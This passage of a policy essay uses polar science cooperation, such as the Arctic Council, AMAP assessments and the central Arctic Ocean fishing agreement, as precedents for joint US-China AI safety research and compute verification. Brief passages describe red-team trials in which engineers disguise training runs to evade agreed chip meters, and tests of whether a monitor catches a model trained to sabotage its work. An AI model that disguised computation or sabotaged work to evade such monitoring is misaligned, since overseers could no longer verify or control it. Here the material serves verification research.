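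No clause can stop B from ignoring all this, announcing that it is leaving and expelling the inspectors the same afternoon. But A would know within hours that it could no longer rely on the limit, whereas New Zealand was still asking for the *Palmer*'s tracking data 21 months after its aircraft found the ship.

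## Setting up joint science between rivals

Even if A and B could verify their limit perfectly, they would not know whether they had set it at the right level. That depends on how dangerous the models are and whether anyone can control them, which somebody has to study. Each state could do this research alone, but neither would have much reason to believe results that its rival produced in private. Rival states have shared polar research since 1957, and under one Arctic agreement they use it to decide whether to lift a ban.

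### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and 67 countries took part. Scientific academies and unions organised it, but governments paid for it and their armed forces often supplied the transport. The organisers picked subjects such as weather, ice and the Earth's magnetic field, in which one country's measurements are of little use without other countries' measurements. The United States built a station at the South Pole and the Soviet Union built Vostok near the south geomagnetic pole, so each had readings that the other's scientists wanted.

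Delegates at a 1955 planning conference in Paris agreed that the work would not affect anyone's territorial claims. This informal understanding let the scientists start before the governments had settled anything, and the Antarctic Treaty later put it into law.

Participants sent their data to World Data Centres in the United States, the Soviet Union and a group of other countries, and the centres exchanged copies. Neither superpower could take back data it had already handed over. The two superpowers also exchanged meteorologists. An American spent the winter of 1957 at Mirny, the main Soviet station, and a Soviet worked at the American weather centre at Little America.

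Sharing worked much less well when the science was closely related to military technology. Australian scientists recorded radiation readings from the satellite Sputnik 2, but the Soviet Union would not give them the code needed to read the signal, and the Australians would not hand over the recordings. An American satellite then found the radiation belts around the Earth that Sputnik 2 had probably passed through.

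The People's Republic of China withdrew from the International Geophysical Year in 1957 because the organisers had admitted Taiwan. Joint AI research could run into the same dispute. It would matter more there, because China is now one of the two countries such research most needs and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

The scientists wanted to keep working in Antarctica after 1958, so they set up what is now the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR). It first met in February 1958, almost two years before the governments signed the treaty. Its members are national scientific bodies. SCAR plans joint projects and advises the treaty's annual meetings, but it has no vote there and can't inspect anyone. These limits have probably helped it last, because a government risks very little by letting its scientists join a committee that can't bind it.

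### From Murmansk to the Arctic Council

Joint science was harder to start in the Arctic, where the superpowers faced each other across the ocean. A few agreements came early, such as the 1973 treaty on polar bears between the Soviet Union and four Western states, but the main push came from pollution. Øvretveit (2023) recounts in *The Future of Arctic Science and Science Diplomacy* that, from the late 1970s, scientists found very high levels of toxic chemicals in the Arctic. The chemicals had come from elsewhere, so researchers on both sides began looking for data across the border.

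In October 1987 Gorbachev gave them political cover with a speech in the Arctic port of Murmansk. He made six proposals: a nuclear-free zone, limits on naval activity, joint development of resources, opening the Northern Sea Route to foreign shipping, scientific research and environmental protection. Øvretveit singles out the last two as the ones on which governments built new institutions. Scientists could start measuring pollution without governments first settling the argument about submarines.

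Finland took up the idea, and in 1991 the eight Arctic states adopted an environmental protection strategy with its own monitoring programme. The Arctic Council absorbed both after 1996. Andreeva (2023), in *Science at Stake*, describes the Council as shaping decisions more than making them, mostly through its working groups. National delegates run each group, Indigenous organisations participate alongside them, and outside scientists do much of the research and writing.

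Andreeva interviewed ten people, including Russian scientists and participants in Council projects, about how this works in practice. They valued the personal networks and the working groups' relative independence from politics. They were less sure that anybody used the results. One Russian scientist called the path from research to policy a "black box". He was overjoyed when politicians began using his phrases without crediting him.

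The groups also kept working through political disputes. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Canada and the United States boycotted several working group meetings, but Russia sponsored more projects than before. In 2019, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blocked a joint ministerial statement over its mention of climate change. His veto did not stop the scientific reports, because they did not depend on that statement.

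### How the Arctic Council produces a pollution assessment

The first assessment by the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), published in 1997 and 1998, is a good example because it produced results. It covered several kinds of pollution, including persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lived chemicals such as the pesticide DDT and industrial compounds known as PCBs. These chemicals build up in fat and become more concentrated at each step of the food chain. In the 1980s, researchers had found that Inuit women in northern Quebec had about five times as much PCB in their breast milk as women in the south of the province, although there was no industry nearby.

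An AMAP assessment goes through roughly these steps:

1. The eight states' delegates agree on a subject.
2. Each state monitors its own territory at its own expense and sends data to specialised centres, for example one in Norway for air pollution.
3. Scientists nominated by the states, with others they invite, combine these data with published research and draft the chapters.
4. Independent specialists review the science, and the states check it for errors about their own territory.
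5. The delegates agree on a shorter summary with recommendations, which goes to the Council's senior officials and ministers.

The important choice is to separate step 3 from step 5. The scientists are responsible for the findings, while governments negotiate the recommendations. A government that dislikes a finding can weaken the advice that follows from it but can't easily remove the finding. It can still leave gaps by not monitoring or not sending data, since other states have no right to come and take samples.

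AMAP also uses ring tests to deal with distrust between laboratories. In a ring test, laboratories in different countries analyse portions of the same blood serum and compare their results. A laboratory that gets a strange result has to find out why, and the others learn how far to trust its measurements without inspecting it.

In 1998, European and North American states signed a protocol restricting persistent organic pollutants, and in 2001 the Stockholm Convention extended controls worldwide, starting with twelve chemicals. The convention's preamble refers to the particular risk to Arctic ecosystems and Indigenous communities. AMAP contributed evidence that the chemicals were reaching people thousands of kilometres from where anyone had used them, although talks on the 1998 protocol were under way before it published. Russia ratified the Stockholm Convention in 2011. The United States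 signed but has never ratified it, which shows that helping to write an assessment does not oblige a government to act on it.

### The 2017 agreement on access

Scientists from different countries could agree on an Arctic project and then fail to get visas, or lose a season while customs officers held their instruments. The eight Arctic states tried to fix this with the Agreement on Enhancing International Arctic Scientific Cooperation, signed in Fairbanks, Alaska, in May 2017. The United States and Russia jointly led the negotiations, and both signed the agreement three years after Russia annexed Crimea.

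The agreement covers the movement of people, equipment and samples across borders, and access to research stations and to areas on land and at sea. Governments also support open access to metadata, which describe what data exist and how they were collected, and encourage open access to the data themselves, with as little delay as possible. The agreement came into force in 2018 for five years and renews for five more unless a party gives notice.

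The agreement's wording is weak. Each state promises only to use its "best efforts" on visas and access to sites, and national law still applies. A Russian or American official could therefore refuse a foreign ship on security grounds without breaking the agreement. It helps researchers whom nobody particularly wants to keep out, by giving them a contact in each government and a text to cite. It would do little for a project that a security service opposed, and most joint AI research would attract the attention of such services.

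### A fishing ban tied to research

The Arctic agreement most similar to proposals for limiting AI concerns fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean. This area covers about 2.8 million square kilometres, which NOAA Fisheries, a US government agency, compares to the size of the Mediterranean. Ice used to cover all of it all year, but part of it is now open water for some of the year, and nobody knows what effects fishing there would have.

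In 2018, the European Union and nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States, signed an agreement to prevent unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. It came into force on 25 June 2021. *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (Balton, 2026) describes two stages of negotiation. The United States first reached a common position with the four other states whose coasts surround the area, including Russia. It then brought in Iceland and the owners of large distant-water fleets: China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Balton, who chaired the talks, thinks each side got something. The Asian states, for example, gained recognition as Arctic players and kept the option of fishing there later.

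The text, in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, does not ban commercial fishing outright. A party may allow its ships to fish commercially only under rules from a regional fisheries body, or under interim rules that the parties adopt themselves. They have to approach interim rules in order:

1. The parties review the science and consider whether the fish would support a sustainable fishery.
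2. They decide whether to begin negotiating a new body to manage fishing.
3. Once talks have begun and they have agreed on ways to keep stocks sustainable, they may adopt interim rules.

Substantive decisions need consensus, and a question is substantive if any party thinks it is. Any of the ten parties can therefore keep the area closed by refusing to adopt interim rules. The exception is an area where the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority. In 2025 the parties made it a priority to coordinate with that commission.

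The initial term is 16 years, ending in June 2037. The agreement then continues for five years at a time unless any party formally objects, either at the last meeting before the term ends or in writing at least six months before it ends. Until 2037 any one party can veto opening the fishery, but one party's objection can end the agreement for everybody when the term expires. A party may also withdraw at any time with six months' notice, which leaves the others bound.

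The agreement required the parties to set up a joint programme of research and monitoring within two years, and to adopt a protocol for sharing data. Their scientists must meet at least every two years, and at least two months before the governments meet, so that officials have the results when they decide. The research must take account of Indigenous and local knowledge. The agreement has no inspectors, and each party ensures that its own ships comply.

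### What the parties have done since 2022

The first full meeting took place in South Korea in November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia sent a delegation, and China sent a relatively senior one, according to Evan Bloom, a former State Department official quoted in SeafoodSource's *Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement on fragile ground as global tensions mount*. Balton writes that Russian experts have taken part in every conference since.

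All ten parties to the agreement (CAOFA) also attended in June 2025, according to the CAOFA Conference of the Parties' *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025). An American chaired the scientific group, and the parties named one Canadian and one Chinese co-lead for its data work. In March 2026 China hosted the scientists in Hangzhou (GMT8 Press' *Our country first hosted the scientific coordination mechanism meeting* (2026)). China has become more involved since 2020, when it was the only signatory missing from the first meeting of a provisional version of the group.

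The science has been slow. Four years after the agreement came into force, scientists were still writing standard methods for collecting data and setting standards for each type of data. The parties praised their "very extensive progress", but noted in the same report that there was little or no mapping and monitoring of the area's ecosystem. The programme relies on whatever ships, staff and money each party chooses to contribute, and one party was worried about the budget for a website.

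The parties have had most trouble with exploratory fishing, which is small-scale fishing to find out whether a commercial fishery would be sustainable. They had to agree on rules for it by June 2024 but failed that month (WWF's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait*) and again in 2025. Negotiators met in Tokyo in February 2026, but the conditions were still not settled as the next conference, in June, approached, according to WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean*.

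Anyone designing an AI agreement would recognize these disputes. In 2025 the parties were discussing who would review and approve fishing plans, what a ship must report, and whether other states could board and inspect it. They also disagreed about which ecosystems counted as vulnerable. China wanted to leave out sea-ice habitats because other fisheries bodies had not classified them that way, while others stressed the ice edge's importance to Arctic life. The question was partly scientific, but the answer would also affect where ships could fish.

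Missing the deadline has not harmed the fish, because a party may allow exploratory fishing only under agreed rules. Disagreement here leaves the restriction in place, whereas the krill rule in the Southern Ocean lapsed when CCAMLR's members disagreed.

### Halting AI until someone shows it is safe

Several proposals for AI have the same form. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a less sweeping rule. A developer would submit a case that its planned training run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power stations do for their plants, and the run should not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied.

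The Arctic agreement shows that China, Russia and the United States can all accept the principle of waiting for evidence. But nobody was fishing there when they signed, and the preamble says commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future. No company had to idle a ship or lay off a crew, and no government gave up tax revenue. AI developers already have models, customers and data centres, so a halt would cost them a great deal immediately.

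The precedent is therefore more useful for training runs larger than anyone has yet attempted than for a limit like Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ FLOP, which many existing models exceed. Even for those larger runs, the comparison is imperfect because developers order chips and start building well before a run begins. Some of the hardware would already be on order or under construction by the time negotiators met.

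Fish stocks may shift quickly as the ice melts, but AI could change much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, then in the two years between meetings, a training run at a fixed compute limit would gain as much ability as if it had used nine times the compute. Over a five-year renewal period, the factor would be 243. A scientific group advising on an AI limit would therefore have to report at least every few months, and it could not spend four years on its methods.

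It is also harder to study advanced AI without building it. Biologists can learn a lot about Arctic cod from sonar and a few small catches. Researchers who want to know whether people can control a model above the limit may need to train one, which would create the kind of model the limit is meant to prevent. The Arctic agreement requires a state that plans exploratory fishing to tell the others its plans and let them comment, keep the fishing small and short, monitor it and report the results. Negotiators could set the same conditions for safety research that requires a training run above the limit. A and B would also need rules about who holds the weights afterwards.

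Finally, someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. The Arctic parties need to know whether the fish could support a sustainable fishery, and biologists have standard ways of estimating stocks. There is no comparable test for whether an AI system is safe. If A and B kept a consensus rule, whichever was behind could keep demanding more research for as long as the halt suited it. But if either could lift the halt alone, the halt wouldn't restrain anyone. They could narrow the argument by writing down beforehand which experiments would count, such as whether a monitoring system catches a model that researchers have trained to sabotage its work. They would still have plenty to disagree about, but this is better than arguing over whether a system is "safe" without first agreeing on what would count as evidence.

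### Choosing topics for joint AI safety research

American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for Americans working on AI safety. Their governments have worked together much less. To do more, they would have to decide which topics they could share without helping a rival build better weapons or models.

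*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking joint work for four risks. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. The paper applies these checks to four areas and concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

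Verification research suits cooperation between rivals because its methods are mostly used to confirm claims that a developer has already made. A method for proving how much compute a training run used is unlikely to make the next model any better. The main danger is that secrets could leak, since people who design a device for monitoring chips may learn where the chips are vulnerable. A partner could also hide a back door in the device and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

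Protocols, meaning written procedures for tasks such as reporting an AI incident, are even safer to share because they record what both sides already know. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so a common definition of an incident would be immediately useful. Writing it would produce little new knowledge, though, and governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies.

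Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, can give a rival useful knowledge. To find the most a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and a technique that works in a test will often work elsewhere. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers then used the same idea in their products. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may also reveal what a government knows about those subjects. Rivals could start with less sensitive tests, such as whether models give false or biased answers.

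Rivals could also copy AMAP's ring tests. Each side would run the same test on the same open-weight model, and they would investigate any difference in the scores. Neither would learn anything about the other's private models, but each would have a better idea of how far to trust the other's published results.

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate interpretability or alignment, but their questions apply easily to both. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They need the model's weights, which rules out joint work on a developer's best private model. Work on published models is fairly safe to share, although researchers who understand a model better may also see how to improve it.

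Alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, is the most awkward subject for rivals to research together. The best-known technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models safer but also much more useful, and so helped turn them into products. A state that is ahead will hesitate to share such a method. But a method that reliably stopped models from deceiving their users would protect everyone, including the state that shared it. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapon, whereas few alignment methods are as easy to separate from the model.

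| Topic | Could it make models more capable? | What might it expose? | A cautious place to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rarely | Chip flaws and site security | Testing power meters on ordinary chips |
| Protocols | Hardly at all | Little, if kept general | A common definition of an incident |
| Shared infrastructure | Possibly, since developers can reuse it | Existing national systems | Open-source testing software |
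| Evaluations | Sometimes, through better prompting | Knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks | False or biased answers |
| Interpretability | Sometimes | Weights, if the model is private | Models with published weights |
| Alignment | Often | Training methods | Methods that are already public |

### Testing the instruments together

The strongest case for starting with verification is that the work would be directly useful. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests. They signed a treaty limiting underground explosions to 150 kilotons in 1974, but disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. The Americans preferred a cable buried close to the bomb, while the Soviets favoured seismometers. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet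 one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a verification protocol that used both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

A and B could run a similar trial before they signed anything. They could rent 1,000 H100s in a third country for about $17.5 million a year, at $2 per chip-hour. B's engineers would disguise training runs as ordinary serving, and A's would try to detect them with the meters both sides had agreed on. Then the teams would swap roles. If the meters miss 5% of disguised runs, the chance that they would catch 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So after 59 catches and no misses, A could be about 95% confident that the meters would catch at least 95% of runs disguised in the same way.

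However, B might save its best disguise for a real violation. It would help to offer prizes for every run that escaped detection and to invite engineers from other countries who had no reason to hold back. A would also test its own disguises at home. The results would still be an upper estimate of how well the meters would work against a government.

The trial site would also need monitoring, because 1,000 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. This would be a burden, but also good practice. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that a shared research cluster could demonstrate verifiable computing methods. They also mention ITER, the international fusion project, which brings rival powers together but is nine years behind schedule. A and B would do better to rent a hall and run a few experiments than to build a large new laboratory.

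### International panels on AI

Panels that summarise existing research are the least demanding form of joint science, and AI now has two large ones. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, a team of researchers writes it, and a secretariat in the British government supports it. Experts nominated by governments comment on the drafts, but the text does not need their approval. The report is therefore quicker to produce than the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which governments approve line by line.

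It also makes the report easier for a government to ignore. The United States and China took part in the interim version in May 2024, along with 28 other countries, but the United States is not on the 2026 edition's list.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may come from the same country or institution. Once a year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects for a UN meeting of governments, but are not supposed to tell governments what to do.

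The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Despite the US government's opposition, the 40 members include two American and two Chinese scientists.

Scientists set up SCAR before there was an Antarctic Treaty, and its members are still scientific bodies. The UN panel could still become a similar source of advice that governments consult when it suits them. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that such efforts can come under political pressure, and a panel that one of the two main rivals opposes may find it hard to persuade that government.

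Neither panel collects new measurements from the states themselves, as AMAP does. AI developers hold the most important data, including the results of internal safety tests and records of what went wrong in training, and an outside panel sees mainly what they choose to publish. For A and B, a smaller joint assessment might be more useful than a seat on either panel. Each state would have its developers report an agreed set of incidents and test results in a common format, and scientists from both states would write up the findings. The governments would then negotiate only over the recommendations. B could still leave things out, as Arctic states can, but A would at least know which of the agreed items B had not reported.

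## Keeping joint science going when relations break down

A joint research programme between rivals may have to survive a crisis unrelated to its subject. The Arctic Council faced one on 24 February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia then held the Council's rotating chair, so the other seven members were due to travel there for meetings.

### How the Arctic Council stopped and partly restarted

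The other seven Arctic Council states took a week to respond. On 3 March they announced they would not go to Russia and were "temporarily pausing" their participation in all meetings, including those of the working groups, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Arctic Council Cooperation following Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022). They said they would urgently look for a way to continue the council's work.

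On 8 June the seven Arctic Council states other than Russia resumed projects in which Russia took no part. All eight states had approved these projects before the war, as the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation* notes, so the seven did not need Russia's agreement to a new plan. *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Balton and Haig, 2026) estimates that roughly 60% of projects could continue.

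Norway took over the Arctic Council chair in May 2023 after discreet talks with Russian officials, and gradually brought the two sides back into contact. That August all eight states agreed that the working groups could make decisions in writing, and in February 2024 they agreed to online meetings (International Arctic Science Committee, *Arctic Council advances resumption of project level work*). The groups were already used to meeting online because of the pandemic. When Denmark took the chair in May 2025, the Council approved its first new projects since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as part of a 41-project plan.

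| Time since the pause began | What the seven states resumed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Projects without Russia |
| About 18 months | Written working-group business with Russia |
| About 2 years | Online working-group meetings with Russia |
| About 3 years | New projects approved by all eight states |
| Not yet, after 4 years and 9 months | Working-group meetings in person, and regular meetings of senior officials or ministers |

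Online meetings are a poor substitute for meeting in person. Balton and Haig explain that the Arctic covers so many time zones that a meeting can last only a few hours before somebody has to work through the night, and people in remote villages often lose their connection. Experts also miss the conversations between sessions where they used to come up with new projects.

The Arctic Council turned 30 in September 2026. Kenneth Høegh, the Greenlander who chairs it for Denmark, called it "alive and kicking" (Thorsson 2026, *Kenneth Høegh's mission to keep the Arctic talking*). Experts from all eight states take part in the working groups, and a Russian official chairs one of them. In June, Denmark completed a trial of small consultations, which brought together senior officials, Indigenous representatives and working-group chairs for the first time since 2022 (Arctic Portal, *Arctic Council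 Tests New Consultation Model to Strengthen Cooperation Amid Ongoing Challenges*).

Little has changed since the anniversary. *Alone Together* (Lanteigne, 2026) noted that Russia again sent no official representatives to October's Arctic Circle Assembly, a large annual conference in Reykjavík. On 27 October the Russian Foreign Ministry called for the Council to resume full work and for scientific contacts free of politics, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. A Danish official told Thorsson that nobody should expect a normal Council without "a satisfactory solution to the war in Ukraine".

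### Western and Russian accounts of the pause

The reason the seven governments gave in March 2022 was that Russia had flagrantly violated the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity, on which the Council's work had long rested. Balton and Haig report that Western governments have since also argued that relaxing the restrictions would be a concession to Russia and would undermine efforts to isolate it.

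In September 2026 Vladislav Maslennikov, a senior Russian Foreign Ministry official, said that political dialogue in the Arctic Council remained suspended "at the West's initiative" and that this seriously harmed the Council's authority (Sputnik's *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026)). Earlier that month he denied that Russia wanted to replace the Council with other bodies (Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026)).

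Maslennikov is right about who suspended the meetings, but he omits the invasion that prompted the decision. Russia has also added to the Council's difficulties. The Belfer Center's *The Future of Arctic Council Innovation* reports that Russia stopped its annual payments in February 2024 "until the resumption of real work". In 2025 Russia blocked a Dutch proposal to host a workshop on search and rescue. It had also left the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, a smaller regional forum, in September 2023.

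Balton and Haig want the Western states to allow working groups to meet in person. They point out that the same governments already meet Russian officials at United Nations agencies and at the yearly conferences on central Arctic Ocean fishing. This is a good argument about consistency but a weaker criticism of the original decision to pause, since meeting Russians in Geneva is not the same as being Russia's guest a month after the invasion. There is no sign that the pause changed what Russia did in Ukraine, although the seven states never claimed that it would.

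Both sides still have a reason to keep the Council, because its collapse would make it easier for outsiders such as China to argue for a different arrangement. In a May 2025 statement, all eight states, including Russia and the United States, reaffirmed that Arctic states should make the decisions about looking after the Arctic (Global Affairs Canada, 2025).

### What scientists lost

The most serious losses were measurements that someone has to make on the ground. Satellites can map vegetation and snow cover, but they can't measure the temperature of permafrost ten metres down. Joint expeditions also stopped. As recently as 2020, Swedish and Russian researchers had sailed together to measure methane escaping from the seabed off Siberia.

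Andreeva found that many of Russia's large biodiversity databases were not easily accessible online, so foreign scientists depended on Russian colleagues they knew to get the data. After institutions cut their ties, those colleagues could still help in theory, but in practice they could hardly send data abroad without involving an institute. One Russian researcher told her in 2022 that he had become "a person from a completely different planet".

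Figures for how much of the Arctic is now cut off differ. Russia has 53% of the Arctic coastline, according to Andreeva, and nearly half of the land, depending on where one draws the region's southern edge. About 40% of the Council's projects could not continue in June 2022. None of these figures measures the share of scientific information lost, which depends on how many stations there were and on whether conditions in Russia differ from those elsewhere.

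*Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues, 2024) addressed that last question using INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north, which had roughly a quarter of its stations in Russia. The study used models of the whole region to compare conditions at the stations, such as temperature, snow and vegetation, with conditions across the Arctic. It then repeated the comparison without the Russian stations.

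The network became markedly less representative without Russia. Some of the biases were as large as the changes climate models predict by the end of this century, so a researcher could mistake the effect of missing Russian data for decades of warming. The differences were especially large for vegetation, according to *Russian dilemma for global arctic science*, a 2024 article reviewing the study.

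A simple formula shows where such a bias comes from. Let r be Russia's share of the Arctic, and let R and W be the average values of some quantity in Russia and in the rest. The true average is rR + (1 − r)W, but scientists without Russian data would report W. Therefore:

bias = r × (W − R)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia makes up half the region and its soil warms by 0.6°C a decade, while soil elsewhere warms by 0.4°C. The true average is 0.5°C, but scientists without Russian data would report 0.4°C. Building more stations in Alaska would make them more confident in the wrong answer, because extra measurements outside Russia reduce random error but don't correct the bias from the missing Russian data.

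The study has limits. It measured how well the stations' locations represent the Arctic, not the error in any particular forecast, and it treated all the Russian stations as lost, although some Russian data still reaches other countries. The network was also uneven before the war. *Russian dilemma for global arctic science* mentions long-standing difficulties with sharing data and agreeing on how to monitor permafrost. It warns that these may now get worse, because isolated groups could start measuring in different ways. If they do, their records will not be comparable even after the border reopens.

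### Cod quotas and Antarctic meetings

While the Arctic Council was suspended, Norway and Russia kept dividing the fish in the Barents Sea. Their joint fisheries commission dates from the mid-1970s and manages the world's largest stock of cod. The cod spawn along the Norwegian coast, but many of the young grow up in Russian waters, so either country could ruin the fishery for both. Each year the commission sets a total catch on the advice of scientists. Norway and Russia then set some of the cod aside for other countries and split the rest equally.

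The scientific advice used to come through the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which suspended its Russian participants in March 2022. Norwegian and Russian scientists responded by forming their own working group and applying the methods they had used in ICES. Each country surveys its own waters, and they combine the results.

The two governments agreed on a cod quota of 340,000 tonnes for 2025, a quarter less than the year before, although the scientists had advised a deeper cut. In 2025 Norway joined the European Union's sanctions on two large Russian fishing companies, and Russian officials threatened to close their waters to Norwegian boats. The commission still agreed on quotas for 2026. This is the best polar example of joint science that both sides kept using throughout the breakdown in relations, and each could soon see what it would lose by stopping.

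The Antarctic Treaty's annual meetings have also gone ahead every year since the invasion, with Russia and Ukraine both present. Both are Consultative Parties, so each can veto the other's proposals. Delegates have protested and walked out during speeches, but they have returned. The right to inspect has also remained in force, and American observers inspected a Russian station in January 2026, almost four years into the war.

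Continued meetings are weaker evidence of successful science than the cod assessments are, because a delegation can attend and object to everything without sharing any measurements. But the meetings keep rules and contacts in place for scientists who want to work together later.

### Why some arrangements survived

The following table compares the polar bodies. "Quick losses" means both sides would soon lose something valuable if the work stopped.

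| Body | Binding treaty? | Quick losses? | Members | After February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Council | No | No | 8 | Stopped, then partly resumed online |
| Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission | Yes | Yes | 2 | Continued |
| Antarctic Treaty meetings | Yes | No | 58, of which 29 vote | Continued, with protests |
| Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement | Yes | No | 10 | Continued in person |
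| ICES | Yes | Partly | 20 | Suspended Russian participants |
| Barents Euro-Arctic Council | No | No | 7 | Western members suspended work, then Russia left |

A binding treaty probably helps joint science continue because it gives governments duties and meeting dates that they would have to break openly, but it cannot make them cooperate. All the bodies that continued have such a treaty, but so does ICES, whose members suspended the Russians anyway. The 2017 agreement on Arctic science is also binding, and it did little to get foreign researchers back into Siberia. A treaty is not always necessary either. The Arctic Council's six Indigenous organisations have no treaty with each other, yet all six, including the one from Russia, met in person in October 2023 (High North News' *Arctic Circle Assembly 2025*).

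Mutual economic need explains the cod commission well, but not the central Arctic Ocean agreement, which covers an area where nobody fishes commercially. The explanation also fails badly outside the polar regions. The European Union bought about 45% of its imported gas from Russia in 2021, and most of that trade collapsed within two years. Both sides needed the trade, but each also saw the other's dependence as something it could exploit.

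Which states belong to a joint body matters more than how many, and a small membership does not seem to help much. The two-country cod commission survived, but so did the Antarctic Treaty, which has 58 parties, while the seven-member Barents council fell apart. In the Arctic Council, Russia was the only member outside a group of seven like-minded states, which could stop the work together. If Western governments had boycotted the Antarctic meetings, they would have left Russia there with China, India and Brazil. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of the agreement on the central Arctic Ocean, which includes China. The International Space Station is a counterexample, because it kept going even though most of Russia's partners in it are Western. However, its American and Russian parts depend on each other, so neither partner could easily leave.

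A narrow task is not enough to keep joint work going either. The Arctic Council excluded military security from the start, but a war in Europe still stopped its work. The exclusion may have helped more in the dispute over Greenland, which the United States has talked of acquiring from Denmark. Denmark chairs the Council, and Høegh refuses to discuss the matter as part of his job. Technical work has partly resumed, though regular high-level meetings have not. So a narrow task may still make it easier to resume work after a stoppage.

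The severity of the break also matters. The Council kept working after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but could not continue as before after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although its members, rules and subjects were the same. In *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?* (Ophaug, 2026), Balton recalls that the United States and Russia jointly led the Council's three binding agreements while they "had problems with each other". Antarctic scientists, however, had worked together through some very bad years of the Cold War. In the mid-1980s, American aircraft carried French scientists to Vostok, the Soviet station, to work on a deep ice core that French laboratories could analyse. The analysis showed that carbon dioxide and temperature had risen and fallen together over 160,000 years.

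The most plausible reading is that joint science survives when both sides would soon miss what the other contributes, or when a country that walked out would leave its rival working with the remaining members. Six bodies and a few outside examples are too few to prove this, since anyone could find some pattern in so small a sample. If the reading is right, it is discouraging for a research programme limited to the United States and China, because no third country would take part and either government might decide that it could manage without the other's results. Including other countries with strong AI research would give each government more to lose by walking out, but would also make secrets harder to protect.

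### Arrests and prosecutions

Scientists may run the greatest risk. Leonid Pshenichnov, a Ukrainian marine biologist, worked for decades on conserving Antarctic waters and advised Ukraine's delegation to CCAMLR, the Southern Ocean fisheries commission. Russian authorities detained him in occupied Crimea in 2025 and accused him of treason, for which he faced prison. In their case against him, they treated him as a Russian citizen who had helped Ukraine and called his support for limits on krill fishing harmful to Russia, although CCAMLR exists to receive this kind of advice.

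*Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks* (Walters, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the Antarctic Treaty states had split between the Global North and the Global South over his detention. The treaty gives scientists on exchange some protection, because only their own country has jurisdiction over them while they are working in Antarctica. That protection did not cover someone arrested at home by a government that claimed him as its citizen.

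Russian Arctic researchers were at risk before the war. In 2020 prosecutors charged Valery Mitko, who led an Arctic science academy in St Petersburg, with passing secrets about underwater acoustics to China, where he had lectured. His lawyers said his material came from public sources. He died under house arrest in 2022, aged 81. Russia and China were on friendly terms, so good relations between governments do not always protect the people who carry information between them. Because of the danger, Andreeva removed the names of interviewees, institutes and working groups from her interviews.

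Some suspicion of visiting researchers is justified. In October 2022, Norwegian police arrested an academic who claimed to be Brazilian at the university in Tromsø, which does much Arctic research. He was actually Mikhail Mikushin, a Russian whom Norway accused of spying and later sent to Russia in a prisoner exchange. A security service that knows of such a case will look hard at the next foreign visitor, even if that visitor is innocent.

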